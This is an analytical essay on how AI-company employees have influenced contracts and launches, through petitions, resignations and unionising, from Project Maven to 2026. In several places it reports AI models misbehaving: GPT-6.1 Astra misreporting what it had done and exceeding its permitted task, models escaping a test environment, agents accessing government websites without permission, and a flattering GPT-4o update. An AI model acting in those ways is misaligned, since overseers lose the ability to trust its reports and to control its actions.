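Many employees may not want a union. The Meta organiser told Bansal that until recently most colleagues had accepted the risk of losing their jobs in return for high pay. Steinhorn cites US figures showing that 3.7% of people in computing and mathematical jobs belong to a union, compared with about 10% of workers in other industries, and attributes the low rate partly to good pay and stock options. One DeepMind employee described Anthropic's staff as "Dario-pilled", meaning devoted to their chief executive and his mission, although some there were becoming interested in organising.

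People who want a union may want it for different reasons. Liguori thinks attention to "rogue" models lets managers avoid responsibility for the military uses they are choosing now. Another DeepMind organiser told Steinhorn that AI staff in the United States seem more worried about the threat to humanity than about military contracts. In London, an employee who wants slower releases but supports defence work might vote against the union, while a colleague who votes for it may not object to the release pace. So even a large majority in the ballot would not give the unions a clear mandate to seek a later launch.

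## What employee pressure has changed so far

Employees at AI companies have won some of the things they asked for without a recognised union or a ballot. Their effect on contracts is easier to track than their effect on launch dates, because outsiders can see whether a company has signed a contract but seldom know how long it would have tested a model without staff pressure. It helps to judge each case by what the staff threatened, what else was pushing the company, and how long any change lasted.

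### Project Maven and Google's principles

Google's part in Project Maven became public in March 2018. The Pentagon programme used AI to analyse drone footage, and many employees objected to helping the military find targets. In April about 3,000 of them signed a letter asking Google to leave the project and promise never to build technology for war. The letter contained no threat to strike or resign en masse, though about a dozen employees reportedly resigned over the project that spring.

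In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI Principles that ruled out weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms. In October, Belfield notes, Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI, a large Pentagon contract for cloud computing. Google gave the new principles as one reason, but it also lacked some of the required security certifications.

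Hundreds of academics had supported the staff over Maven, and the press covered the dispute closely. Giving way also cost little for a company of Google's size. Press reports put Google's initial share of the contract at around $9 million, although some managers hoped it would lead to much more.

Google did not take up that contract again, but Amazon and Microsoft took over the drone work, according to Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). Employee pressure had changed who did the work but had not stopped it. The principles lasted until February 2025, when Google reversed its ban on AI for weapons and surveillance, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits*. The ban had lasted six years and eight months, a long time in this industry, but it was only company policy, and the employees who had won it had no power to keep it.

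Google's staff also campaigned in 2018 against Project Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China that the company had kept secret from most of them. Members of Congress and human rights groups objected too, and in July 2019 Google told a Senate committee that it had ended the project. Belfield quotes two anonymous employees who called fighting one project at a time "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". Their criticism was reasonable, since each campaign had to find its own supporters and none gave staff a say in the next decision.

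### The Pentagon letters of 2026

In February 2026 Anthropic was negotiating with the Pentagon over how the military could use its model Claude. The company wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that choose and strike targets without direct human oversight. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" and was asking Google and OpenAI for the same terms.

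On Thursday 26 February, employees of those two companies published an open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to stand together and refuse the two uses that Anthropic had refused. They argued that the Pentagon was using each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". The signatories did not threaten to take any action if their leaders ignored them.

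The letter gained signatures quickly. By that evening, Axios counted more than 160 from Google and more than 40 from OpenAI. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic* later put the total at over 450. WrittenlyHub's *600+ Google and OpenAI Employees Just Signed a Joint Letter*, from a minor site, gives 573 from Google and 93 from OpenAI on 28 February. Nolan reported nearly 900 on 10 March, and TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* puts the total at almost 1,000. The Decoder reported that more than 100 Google AI employees wrote separately to Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, to ask for the same limits.

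On the evening the letter appeared, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff in a memo that he shared Anthropic's two red lines but still wanted a contract for classified work (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight*). The next day, hours after Anthropic's talks collapsed, OpenAI announced a deal. OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" but negotiated the right to build in technical safeguards and to place some employees inside the Pentagon to oversee safety (Newser's *Altman*).

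Many employees were unhappy. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist at OpenAI, wrote publicly that he did not think "this deal was worth it". By Monday, Altman was telling staff that the company "shouldn't have rushed", and the two sides had agreed to change the contract. Axios saw the new wording, which bars the system from being "intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The new wording also covers personal data bought from brokers, such as location records, while the earlier version mentioned only private information. Altman added that intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency could not use OpenAI's services without a further change to the contract.

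This was a real concession, and it came within three days, but staff pressure was only part of the reason. Customers were protesting too, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store for the first time, according to Nolan's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon* (2026). The Pentagon also gave up little. One official told Axios that the dispute with Anthropic had never been about mass surveillance.

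The revision did not address autonomous weapons, the staff's other demand. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, noted this omission but thought the revision was a significant improvement on surveillance. Legal experts also doubted how far OpenAI could enforce the new terms, and the meaning of "intentionally" is open to dispute. The language was agreed but unsigned when Axios reported it on 3 March. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the deal, saying that surveillance and lethal autonomy "deserved more deliberation than they got".

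Altman did not accept that employees should have a say in how the military uses OpenAI's technology. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* relays a New Yorker account of his reply to staff who raised concerns about Pentagon work. He told them they might approve of one military operation and oppose another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that."

Google employees supplied most of the signatures, but the company conceded less. In spring 2026 it signed an agreement that lets the Pentagon use its AI for "any lawful use". Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* describes language in it against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Google has no right to veto the government's decisions.

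This contrasts with 2018, when employees of the same company made a similar demand. One difference is that a larger share of the workforce signed in 2018, when some 3,000 signatures represented about 3.5% of Alphabet's employees. The 573 signatures from Google in 2026 represented about 0.3% of a workforce of nearly 200,000, and even 1,000 would have been only 0.5%. Refusing the Pentagon had also become far more expensive, as Anthropic was finding out.

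When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, the administration cancelled its government contracts and labelled it a "supply-chain risk". Officials had previously applied that label only to foreign companies, to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. Anthropic filed two lawsuits. Within hours, more than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Dean, filed a brief supporting it, warning that the label would harm American AI as a whole. *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines* (Voss, 2026) reports that a federal judge ruled the designation unlawful in August. The Pentagon still affirmed its ban on Anthropic's Mythos model on 3 September, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026).

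Dario Amodei drew the red lines behind this refusal himself, so Anthropic's staff did not have to force it, but they may have made it harder for him to back down. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios article from 2 October, reports that researchers complicated the company's later efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon.

### GPT-4o and the time allowed for testing

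Employees who wanted more time before a launch have mostly had less success. In spring 2024, OpenAI's safety team had a new testing procedure to apply to GPT-4o, a model due out in May. Managers pressed the team to finish in under a week to meet the launch date, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began*, which relays a Washington Post report. The company sent invitations to the launch party before testing began, and one source said, "We basically failed at the process."

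There is no sign that anyone on the team threatened to resign or refused to approve the model, and OpenAI launched it on schedule. A spokeswoman, Lindsey Held, acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but said the company "didn't cut corners". A member of the preparedness team agreed that the testing had met OpenAI's obligations, but called the approach "just not the best way to do it" and said the company was rethinking it.

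No outside body could have required more time. Companies ran their own safety tests and then sent the results to the federal government for review, according to Futurism's *We basically failed at the process*.

The rethink did not lead to longer tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to assess its latest models, compared with months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. OpenAI replied that it had made testing more efficient, partly by automating it. That may well be true of tests a computer can run, but automation is less helpful for finding dangers nobody has thought to test for.

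Later that month OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Some expert testers had warned that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it went ahead. It began withdrawing the update within days. The failure persuaded managers to give such warnings more weight, and OpenAI promised to let problems of this kind block a launch even when it could not measure them precisely.

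Something similar happened on a larger scale in 2026. Two OpenAI employees warned about poor monitoring, but executives put the release schedule first. Months later, the company's models left a test environment in the Hugging Face incident. The New York Times, which revealed the warnings, reported that Greg Brockman, the president, and Dane Stuckey, the chief information security officer, made many of the day-to-day security decisions, and that Altman was not closely involved. Outside researchers who reported security flaws said the company at first disregarded them too, so the problem went beyond managers discounting their own staff.

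In August OpenAI announced that it was securing its research environments and extending its monitoring of models' written reasoning. It cited the incident and early evidence of Astra's skill at cyberattacks. The two employees had emailed months earlier to ask for better monitoring, but OpenAI announced these changes only after the accident.

David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches, resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) recounts his argument that OpenAI works by trial and error, releasing a model, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He says this "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the models become more capable. If he is right, an extra week of testing would help with one model but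 leave the method unchanged. OpenAI responded that it continues to improve its safety measures.

In March 2026, OpenAI indefinitely shelved a planned "adult mode" that would have let its chatbot hold erotic conversations. Employees worried about risks to children and about users becoming emotionally dependent on it. Investors shared those worries, and the company's wellbeing advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot*, which draws on the Financial Times and the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI had gone ahead with the plan in January despite the advisers' objections, then delayed the launch before shelving it. Because investors and advisers also objected, it is impossible to measure how much employees influenced the decision. The feature was also optional, and OpenAI could drop it without holding back a new model.

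### GPT-6.1 Astra: staff pressure or a company rule?

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September 2026 is the best candidate for a major launch that employees stopped. The Associated Press attributed the delay to security concerns "voiced by its researchers" (Beaumont, *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns*). The company had planned to release the model in October and build it into ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex.

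Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that tests found the model more deceptive than its predecessor. In some tests, it did not accurately report what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted task without checking back.

These accounts are compatible because researchers run the tests. When they report a bad result and managers hold back the model, the company's procedure is working as intended. Nobody has to threaten anything, so the bargaining model doesn't apply.

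Most of the evidence fits this explanation. Saachi Jain, who announced that the model had missed the bar, is responsible for applying it as head of safety systems. No published account describes managers who wanted to launch the model and gave way to their staff. OpenAI's safety overview for the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, also shows that the company already had an alignment test that a model must pass before employees can use it internally, though that requirement cannot by itself explain a decision about public release.

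The rule was also less definite than the one OpenAI had applied to GPT-6 Astra a few weeks earlier, when the model's "Critical" rating triggered written requirements. For GPT-6.1, Jain described a trade-off between the model's greater persistence at finishing tasks, which customers want, and its unauthorised behaviour. Somebody had to decide how much unauthorised behaviour was too much, and the atmosphere at the company could have influenced that decision.

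The atmosphere in September was tense. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models the week before, after disclosing that its AI agents had accessed government websites without permission. Altman had joined the calls for a slowdown and was due to address the company's developer conference the next day, when AI executives were also due to meet President Trump. Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis* describes growing dread among employees, a public backlash and two companies hurrying to go public. Another accident at that point would have been very damaging, which made a delay less damaging by comparison.

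Fear of losing staff may also have contributed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, as arguing that even more researchers would have left without the company's earlier pause in August. By then OpenAI had already lost Johannes Heidecke, Jain's predecessor as head of safety systems, along with its head of ethics and two other senior people who had worked on safety or the company's mission. Freedman was giving an outsider's opinion, but managers knew about these departures.

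The most likely explanation is that OpenAI applied its own standard, and that incidents and worried staff had made managers more willing to apply it strictly. If so, employees played an important part in the decision, mainly by running the tests and reporting the results, and did not force a delay on unwilling managers.

The delay was also fairly short. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, two to seven weeks after its predecessor had been due to launch sometime in October. Two months after the decision, OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing releases generally. If so, the change in standards may matter more than what happened to one model.

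### Researchers and company policy

Curi's article describes a small group of elite researchers with much broader influence, who have challenged executives, shaped company policy and complicated negotiations with Washington. It attributes their power to their scarcity. One OpenAI investor told Axios that the heads of AI companies must prioritise safety and accept regulation if they want to keep the best researchers.

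In the most concrete example, Brockman dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that campaigns for the AI industry, after some researchers had openly criticised it. Employees also say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill in California on independent audits.

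OpenAI told Axios that its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology and how fast that technology is advancing. Sources close to the companies said executives wanted to shape the rules because a political backlash was growing and some regulation had come to look inevitable. Either reason could explain the decisions without any staff pressure. But a source close to the administration did see the researchers' influence, and complained that they had "neutered" OpenAI as a leader on policy.

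None of the policies in the article concerns a launch date. Support for an audit bill could eventually slow releases, but a company can back such a bill and still ship its next model on time. The article appeared the day after OpenAI dismissed its three safety researchers. Curi treats the dismissals as a sign that the company will tolerate only so much dissent.

Companies can give way to pressure even when nobody has threatened to leave. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks pressure from employees, journalists and campaigners has achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort, partly because many people inside the companies want to do the right thing. He says companies are also scared that their staff will "conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire the people they need.

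Wiblin's argument adds to the left side of the inequality in the bargaining model, because a company that ignores a petition may lose not only a few of the signatories but also colleagues who never signed and people who would otherwise have applied. Suppose a scandal leads 50 strong candidates to choose another lab, and each would have been worth $20 million to the company. The company loses $1 billion, as much as the one-month delay in the earlier example would cost, even if nobody resigns. Managers can't observe this loss directly, so they may overestimate it as easily as underestimate it.

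The argument explains the quick revision of OpenAI's Pentagon contract quite well. It explains the October dismissals less well, which were bound to alarm the researchers a safety-minded lab wants to hire. Either OpenAI thought protecting its secrets was worth the risk of losing such researchers, or it feared losing them less than Wiblin supposes. Wiblin also wants more people to apply this kind of pressure, so he has reason to judge its record generously.

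One of Wiblin's own examples shows how limited a concession can be. In 2026 Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal law under which the government could halt a training run only by proving to a single court that a catastrophe was imminent. Each order would expire after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden most state laws on AI safety. After fierce criticism, Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about the states, and Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. But when Wiblin wrote, the company was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt training or release. Wiblin urged Anthropic's employees to keep objecting.

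### The cases side by side

The table leaves out Anthropic's refusal and its draft law, because staff did not clearly bring about either.

| Case | What staff wanted | What they threatened | What the company did | What else was pushing it | Did the change last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | An end to the contract | Nothing in the letter; about a dozen resigned | Let the contract lapse and published principles | Academics and the press | The contract, yes; the ban on weapons work, until February 2025 |
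| Project Dragonfly, 2018 | An end to the project | Nothing jointly; a few resigned | Ended it by July 2019 | Congress and human rights groups | Yes |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More time for testing | Nothing known | Launched on schedule | A fixed launch date | No change to last |
| OpenAI's Pentagon deal, 2026 | No mass surveillance or autonomous weapons | Nothing in the letter; at least one resigned | Signed, then added limits on surveillance | Customers and the press | Agreed in March 2026, without new limits on weapons |
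| Google's Pentagon deal, 2026 | The same | Nothing in the letter | Signed for "any lawful use", with no veto | The Pentagon, in the other direction | No change to last |
| OpenAI's adult mode, 2026 | No launch, or at least more caution | Nothing known | Shelved it indefinitely | Investors and advisers | No launch date set in March 2026 |
| Monitoring of OpenAI's tests, 2026 | Better monitoring | Nothing known | Kept to its schedule | Release deadlines | Improved only after the Hugging Face incident |
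| Brockman's donation, 2026 | No more support for the group | Nothing known | Brockman dropped a further $25 million | A political backlash | Too early to tell |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Attention to bad test results | Nothing known | Shelved the model | Incidents, company rules and a planned share sale | A later model came out in mid-November |

Unlike OpenAI's employees in November 2023, staff in these cases never jointly threatened to leave. The bargaining model therefore fits the record less well than one might expect. Companies gave way because they had an unspoken fear of losing people, as Wiblin thinks, because staff had persuaded them, or because others were pushing for the same thing.

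### Are yes-or-no demands easier to win?

The cases suggest that staff do better when they ask for a yes-or-no decision, such as dropping a contract, than when they ask for more of something, such as testing. Six of the nine demands were roughly yes-or-no (Maven, Dragonfly, the two Pentagon deals, adult mode and the donation), and staff got at least part of what they wanted in five of them. The other three were about how much testing or safety was enough, and GPT-6.1 was the only one where the company did what its researchers' findings warranted.

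One reason to expect this pattern is that everybody can see whether a company has renewed a contract, so staff know when they have won and the company can't quietly go back on its word. Another is that a yes-or-no demand is easier to unite behind. Suppose 100 employees object to a plan for one week of testing. Forty would settle for two weeks, 35 want four and 25 want eight. If management offers two, it satisfies 40 employees and leaves the other 60 split between four weeks and eight. It is harder for a company to make a partial concession on a contract, though OpenAI did so in March by conceding on surveillance but not on weapons.

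Nine cases can't establish the pattern, however. Staff succeeded at least partly in six of them. If the kind of demand made no difference and those six successes had fallen among the nine cases by chance, yes-or-no demands would have done at least this well about 23% of the time. The figure also depends on how one classifies a couple of doubtful cases:

- If OpenAI's revised Pentagon deal counts as a defeat, because it left out weapons, the figure rises to 40%.
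- If GPT-6.1 drops out, because a company rule explains it better than staff pressure, the figure falls to 11%.

The cases are not a random sample either. Journalists report disputes that become public, so they would miss successes on the amount of testing, such as a tester quietly winning an extra week. Failed petitions also tend to be forgotten. Belfield mentions several letters from 2018 about technology companies' work for US immigration agencies, which had no clear success. Counting those letters as defeats would weaken the pattern, while including OpenAI's quick retreat over its exit agreements in 2024 would strengthen it.

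How much each company stood to lose by agreeing may explain the results just as well. Maven, adult mode and the donation were minor matters for the companies, whereas GPT-4o was OpenAI's main new product that spring. Google refused its staff's yes-or-no demand in 2026, when turning down the Pentagon could have brought it the treatment that Anthropic had received. Separating the two explanations would require cases in which staff made a yes-or-no demand when the company had much to lose by agreeing, or asked for more testing when it had little to lose. The clearest case of the first kind is the demand for Altman's return in November 2023, which succeeded, but staff also threatened to resign and had the support of investors.

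If the form of the demand matters, employees who want slower releases could ask the company to agree, before anyone knows the results, not to launch a model that fails a particular test or that outside evaluators have had for less than 30 days. Any argument shortly before launch would then be about whether the model had met those conditions. The GPT-6.1 case came closer to this than the GPT-4o case, because the GPT-6.1 researchers could point to specific failures, while the testers in 2024 could say only that they had not had enough time.

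## Is it more effective to stay or to leave?

The researchers who reported GPT-6.1 Astra's failures could do so because they still worked at OpenAI. Days after the company shelved that model, David Robinson resigned and publicly warned that AI companies weren't being nearly careful enough. People who agree that a lab is moving too fast often disagree about whether staying or leaving does more good. Their disagreement is partly moral and partly about what happens after people leave, and past resignations offer some evidence on the latter.

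### Ten people on the inside

Shlegeris (2025), in *Ten people on the inside*, imagined a company rushing to build advanced AI. Its leaders sometimes mention the risks, but only ten employees take seriously the danger that AI systems will escape human control. The ten have too little influence to make anybody wait. But many startups let staff do whatever they are willing to organise themselves, and Shlegeris thought the ten could achieve a good deal if they asked almost nothing of their colleagues and the company found it easier to leave them alone than to fire them.

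Delaying a launch is about the most expensive thing the ten employees could ask a lab to do. So even if Shlegeris is right, they might make a model safer without delaying its release at all.

Some people with experience of the labs found even this too hopeful. One, drawing on time at Google, replied that employees can do almost nothing useful without inconveniencing colleagues. Even finding out what another team is doing means bothering that team, because information spreads poorly in any fast-moving company of a thousand people. Another added that engineers whose systems barely work will resist any change that might break them.

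They also thought Shlegeris had assumed too many resources. Ten people would make up 1% of a research staff of a thousand, but Shlegeris gave them about 3% of the computing power because managers would find some of their requests reasonable. The critic with experience of Google guessed 0.3%, because the company would value their work less than other research. If a lab spent, say, $10 billion a year on computing, the ten would have $30 million of it instead of $300 million. The critic accepted that they could still do useful work with that, but doubted that ten safety researchers picked at random would have the political skill to get much done.

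Shlegeris usually advises worried employees to stay at a company that has very few safety staff, though it depends on their skills. This advice doesn't extend to Anthropic, which has many safety staff, so losing one would matter less.

### What a resignation can do

Someone who resigns stops helping to build the next model, but the loss of their work alone slows a lab very little. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers, takes six months to replace one, and hires somebody who gets 90% as much done. In the first year, the lab loses about 0.055% of its research, or roughly five hours of progress. If the person who left was ten times as productive as the average researcher, the lab loses about two days. If that person joins a rival, the industry may lose nothing.

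A resignation can do more damage if it puts other people off the company. Partly for this reason, Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* recommends quitting and speaking out, as well as objecting from inside. A resignation also informs the public, and people have reason to believe somebody who has given up a lot of money to speak.

Some people go further and argue that safety researchers make a lab respectable, so if they all left, the lab could no longer claim to be working on safety. But much ordinary training work, such as getting a model to follow instructions, looks like safety research to a policymaker. Most of the people who do that work wouldn't quit, and the lab could point to them instead.

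The main objection to leaving is that the replacement will probably be almost as good at the job and much less worried about it. The worried employee will also be absent when staff might persuade management to pause. In the earlier example of a petition among ten colleagues, nobody would have signed if Ana had resigned the month before, because she was the only one willing to sign first.

A less obvious drawback of staying is that it can change the employee. People tend to overestimate their influence on colleagues and underestimate their colleagues' influence on them. An employee who plans to leave if things get worse may get used to each change for the worse. If they write down in advance what would make them resign, they can check their later judgment against it.

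### The argument over quitting in protest

Scott Alexander's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* opens with the question of whether safety-conscious staff should quit in protest or "stay and fight". Alexander had already argued against quitting as a general rule in "Against SURA" (SURA stands for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness"). According to the definition quoted in TheZvi's *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, supporters of SURA think that worried employees should quit whatever their role, even if they consider their company better than its competitors, and that worried companies and countries should also stop unilaterally.

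Alexander wants a global pause but doubts there will be one. If there isn't, a lot will depend on whether the leading companies employ people who take the danger seriously, and SURA would remove those people. Alexander also thinks the strategy makes a pause less likely.

TheZvi accepts that if everyone quit at once, it would hurt the chances of building AI safely without a pause. But only a few people are likely to quit, and TheZvi thinks a few more resignations with public warnings would probably improve both the chances of a pause and the chances of building AI safely without one. TheZvi also argues on moral grounds that helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason, and that "somebody else would do it" isn't one.

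Much of the dispute depends on how badly things would go without a pause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a pause and, if it happens, a 95% chance that AI turns out well. Suppose also that a wave of resignations would raise the chance of a pause by one percentage point but leave the labs less careful.

- If AI would otherwise have a 70% chance of turning out well without a pause, the resignations do more harm than good once they lower that chance by about a third of a point.
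- If it would have only a 10% chance, they are worthwhile unless they lower it by more than about one point.

These figures are invented, but people in the debate do differ roughly this way. Alexander puts the overall chance of disaster at 25% and thinks a really good effort without a global pause would succeed more than 90% of the time. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect one side to solve the problem with a lead of six to twelve months.

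TheZvi also points out that what is right for the world as a whole needn't be right for each person. The world may need some people to campaign for a pause and others to make AI safer in case there isn't one. That seems correct. An employee therefore has to consider what their colleagues are likely to do, because the tenth safety researcher to leave a team of ten does more harm inside the company than the first.

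### Leaving to found Anthropic

Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until late 2020, when he and a group of colleagues began to leave. They started Anthropic in 2021. Quartz's *OpenAI staffers who are supposed to make sure AI doesn't go rogue* attributes the split to disagreement over safety, while Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up* reports that the founders cited concerns about governance.

The departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI is the most consequential exit so far and the hardest to judge. Anthropic adopted different rules, including the trust that elects most of its board and the original promise to pause. OpenAI published its own safety framework three months after Anthropic's, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. The founders may therefore have influenced OpenAI's written policies more by leaving than they could have by staying.

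Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and, by its own account, used it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Claude went on sale in March 2023. Anthropic lost an early lead by waiting, and the delay didn't stop the public race from starting.

Anthropic has since become one of OpenAI's main justifications for hurrying. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits*, Sam Altman declared a "code red" over ChatGPT in December 2025, after Google released a stronger model and as Anthropic's Claude improved at writing code. A former employee said that competition with Google and Anthropic left OpenAI with "less of a luxury to slow down". Anthropic used much the same reasoning two months later when it dropped its unconditional promise to pause. In *The Singularity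 Paradox*, Alberto mocks this pattern, saying that people founded xAI to stop Anthropic from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and OpenAI to stop DeepMind.

Nobody knows how OpenAI would have behaved if Anthropic's founders had stayed. They might have supported the board in November 2023, when it had so few allies inside the company that it discussed a merger with Anthropic. But Amodei had objected to Altman's conduct while working there, without much success, and Google would have competed with OpenAI anyway. The founding of Anthropic probably improved the rules that labs write for themselves, but it more likely sped up releases than slowed them, because a third company now releases leading models every few months.

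### The safety departures of 2024

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. They had led its Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems more capable than people. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and soon joined Anthropic, according to PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity*. Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, left in October, and Rosie Campbell followed. Both said they could be more effective outside OpenAI.

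Quartz checked the names of departing employees against a copy of the 2023 letter calling for Altman's return, which had 702 signatures. Leike, his Superalignment colleague William Saunders, and Daniel Kokotajlo weren't on it, though they may have signed later. This fits the worry that resignations remove the people most willing to disagree with their colleagues.

Some changes at OpenAI followed the resignations. The company dropped its restrictive exit agreements after Kokotajlo refused to sign one. Eleven days after Leike's public criticism, the board set up the Safety and Security Committee, which initially included Altman. The timing suggests that the resignations helped bring about the committee, which can now block a release. But when OpenAI announced the committee, it also disclosed that it had begun training its next frontier model. It also broke up both the Superalignment team and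 Brundage and Campbell's former team, and within a year testers had only days to examine new models.

Not everyone who left was protesting. Shlegeris talked to many people who thought their company was too careless, and most left because they found working there unpleasant and expected to do better research elsewhere. Most didn't directly criticise the company afterwards. One former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the leadership influenced their decision to leave, but particular safety policies did not. If the policies had been the reason, the employee would have raised specific objections inside the company first.

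In October 2026 New York Magazine interviewed eight people who had left the three leading labs. According to a summary on the Chinese site Huxiu, they had known about the risks when they joined, and some had joined because of them, but they had lost trust in the companies' leaders. Someone who no longer trusts the leaders has little reason to keep arguing from inside the company.

Employees who leave can also do work that no lab would pay for. Kokotajlo helped found the AI Futures Project, which later estimated that Anthropic's training delay would achieve little. Brundage founded AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies.

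### The exits of early 2026

The next group of senior people left for various reasons, as the Irish Times, Scripps News, Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning 'world is in peril'* (2026) and NDTV's *"AI Could Kill All Humans", Then Why Race To Build It* reported.

| Who left | Job | Stated or reported reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tom Cunningham, OpenAI (late 2025) | Economist | Thought research was giving way to promotion of the company |
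| Jerry Tworek, OpenAI | Vice-president of research | Couldn't get enough computing power and staff for a different kind of research |
| Andrea Vallone, OpenAI | Head of model policy research | Had an "impossible" task protecting users who were growing attached to ChatGPT |
| Zoë Hitzig, OpenAI | Researcher | Feared that advertising would lead ChatGPT to manipulate its users |
| Mrinank Sharma, Anthropic | Head of safeguards research | Saw constant pressure to "set aside what matters most" |
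| Alex Turner, Google DeepMind | Researcher | Left after the company's Pentagon agreement |

None of these people is on record as leaving mainly to delay a launch, and Tworek wanted more resources rather than a slower company. Their departures had no obvious effect on release pace. Sharma resigned, and later that month Anthropic weakened its promise to pause. Vallone left OpenAI for Anthropic, so that departure helped a rival lab.

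### Coxon and the resignations that followed

Jacob Coxon's departure from Anthropic in September 2026 had much more visible effects. Coxon had spent three years on pretraining research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and said neither company was acting responsibly. According to *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), his posts had 169 million views within days, about 28 times as many as Leike's.

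Within a week, some employees were urging executives to pause development, The Irish Times reported. Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was willing to slow down alongside its rivals. Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress in AI, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis supported it. TheZvi's *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* quotes polling by David Shor that found public attention to AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year, though AI still ranked 22nd among 39 issues.

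Another resignation may not have the same effect as Coxon's. Lambert (2026) argues in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* that earlier warnings came when people were less receptive, and that the Hugging Face incident and rapid scientific results had since changed that. Coxon also had help from people who stayed. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who each lead a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed some of his claims. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Marks wrote, "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Without their support, Anthropic could more easily have treated Coxon as one unhappy newcomer.

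Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree", but as paddo noted, he then published a plan to keep building. Anthropic kept releasing new models, and its delay to pretraining came almost three months after the resignation. The September debate may have made that delay easier to announce, but Amodei had been saying since January that AI was progressing too fast.

The October resignations drew less attention. Robinson, who doesn't share Coxon's fear of extinction, wanted labs to hire safety experts from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with that background. TheZvi, in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI as calling the core of this criticism "substantial and correct". But OpenAI has not announced a change of method in response.

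Sofia Liguori resigned from Google DeepMind over military contracts. She had joined in 2023 to work on electricity grids, and her farewell letter also called the race to deploy AI agents "a terrible idea" (Biddle, 2026, *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*). Robert O'Callahan left the lab that autumn because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and cheaper, and he thought AI was already moving too fast. He is one of the few people who gave pace as their reason for leaving and had worked directly on it. Neither departure visibly changed Google's plans.

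### When each course does more

Staying makes the most sense for employees whose work informs decisions about a model. Someone who runs the tests for a safety framework can report a failure that obliges managers to act. If the result is ambiguous, a less worried successor might interpret it more leniently. The case for staying is stronger if few colleagues share the employee's concern, or if enough share it to organise. It is weaker if managers keep ignoring the results, or if the employee has stopped reporting bad ones to stay on good terms with managers.

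A researcher who makes models more capable, as Coxon did, usually has less say over whether the company launches them, and so gives up less influence by leaving. They may achieve more from outside if they can describe what they saw without breaking a confidentiality agreement and if remaining colleagues will confirm it. Leaving quietly for a similar job at another lab achieves very little. Leaving for a company with stricter rules may put pressure on the old employer to adopt similar ones, but it also strengthens a competitor.

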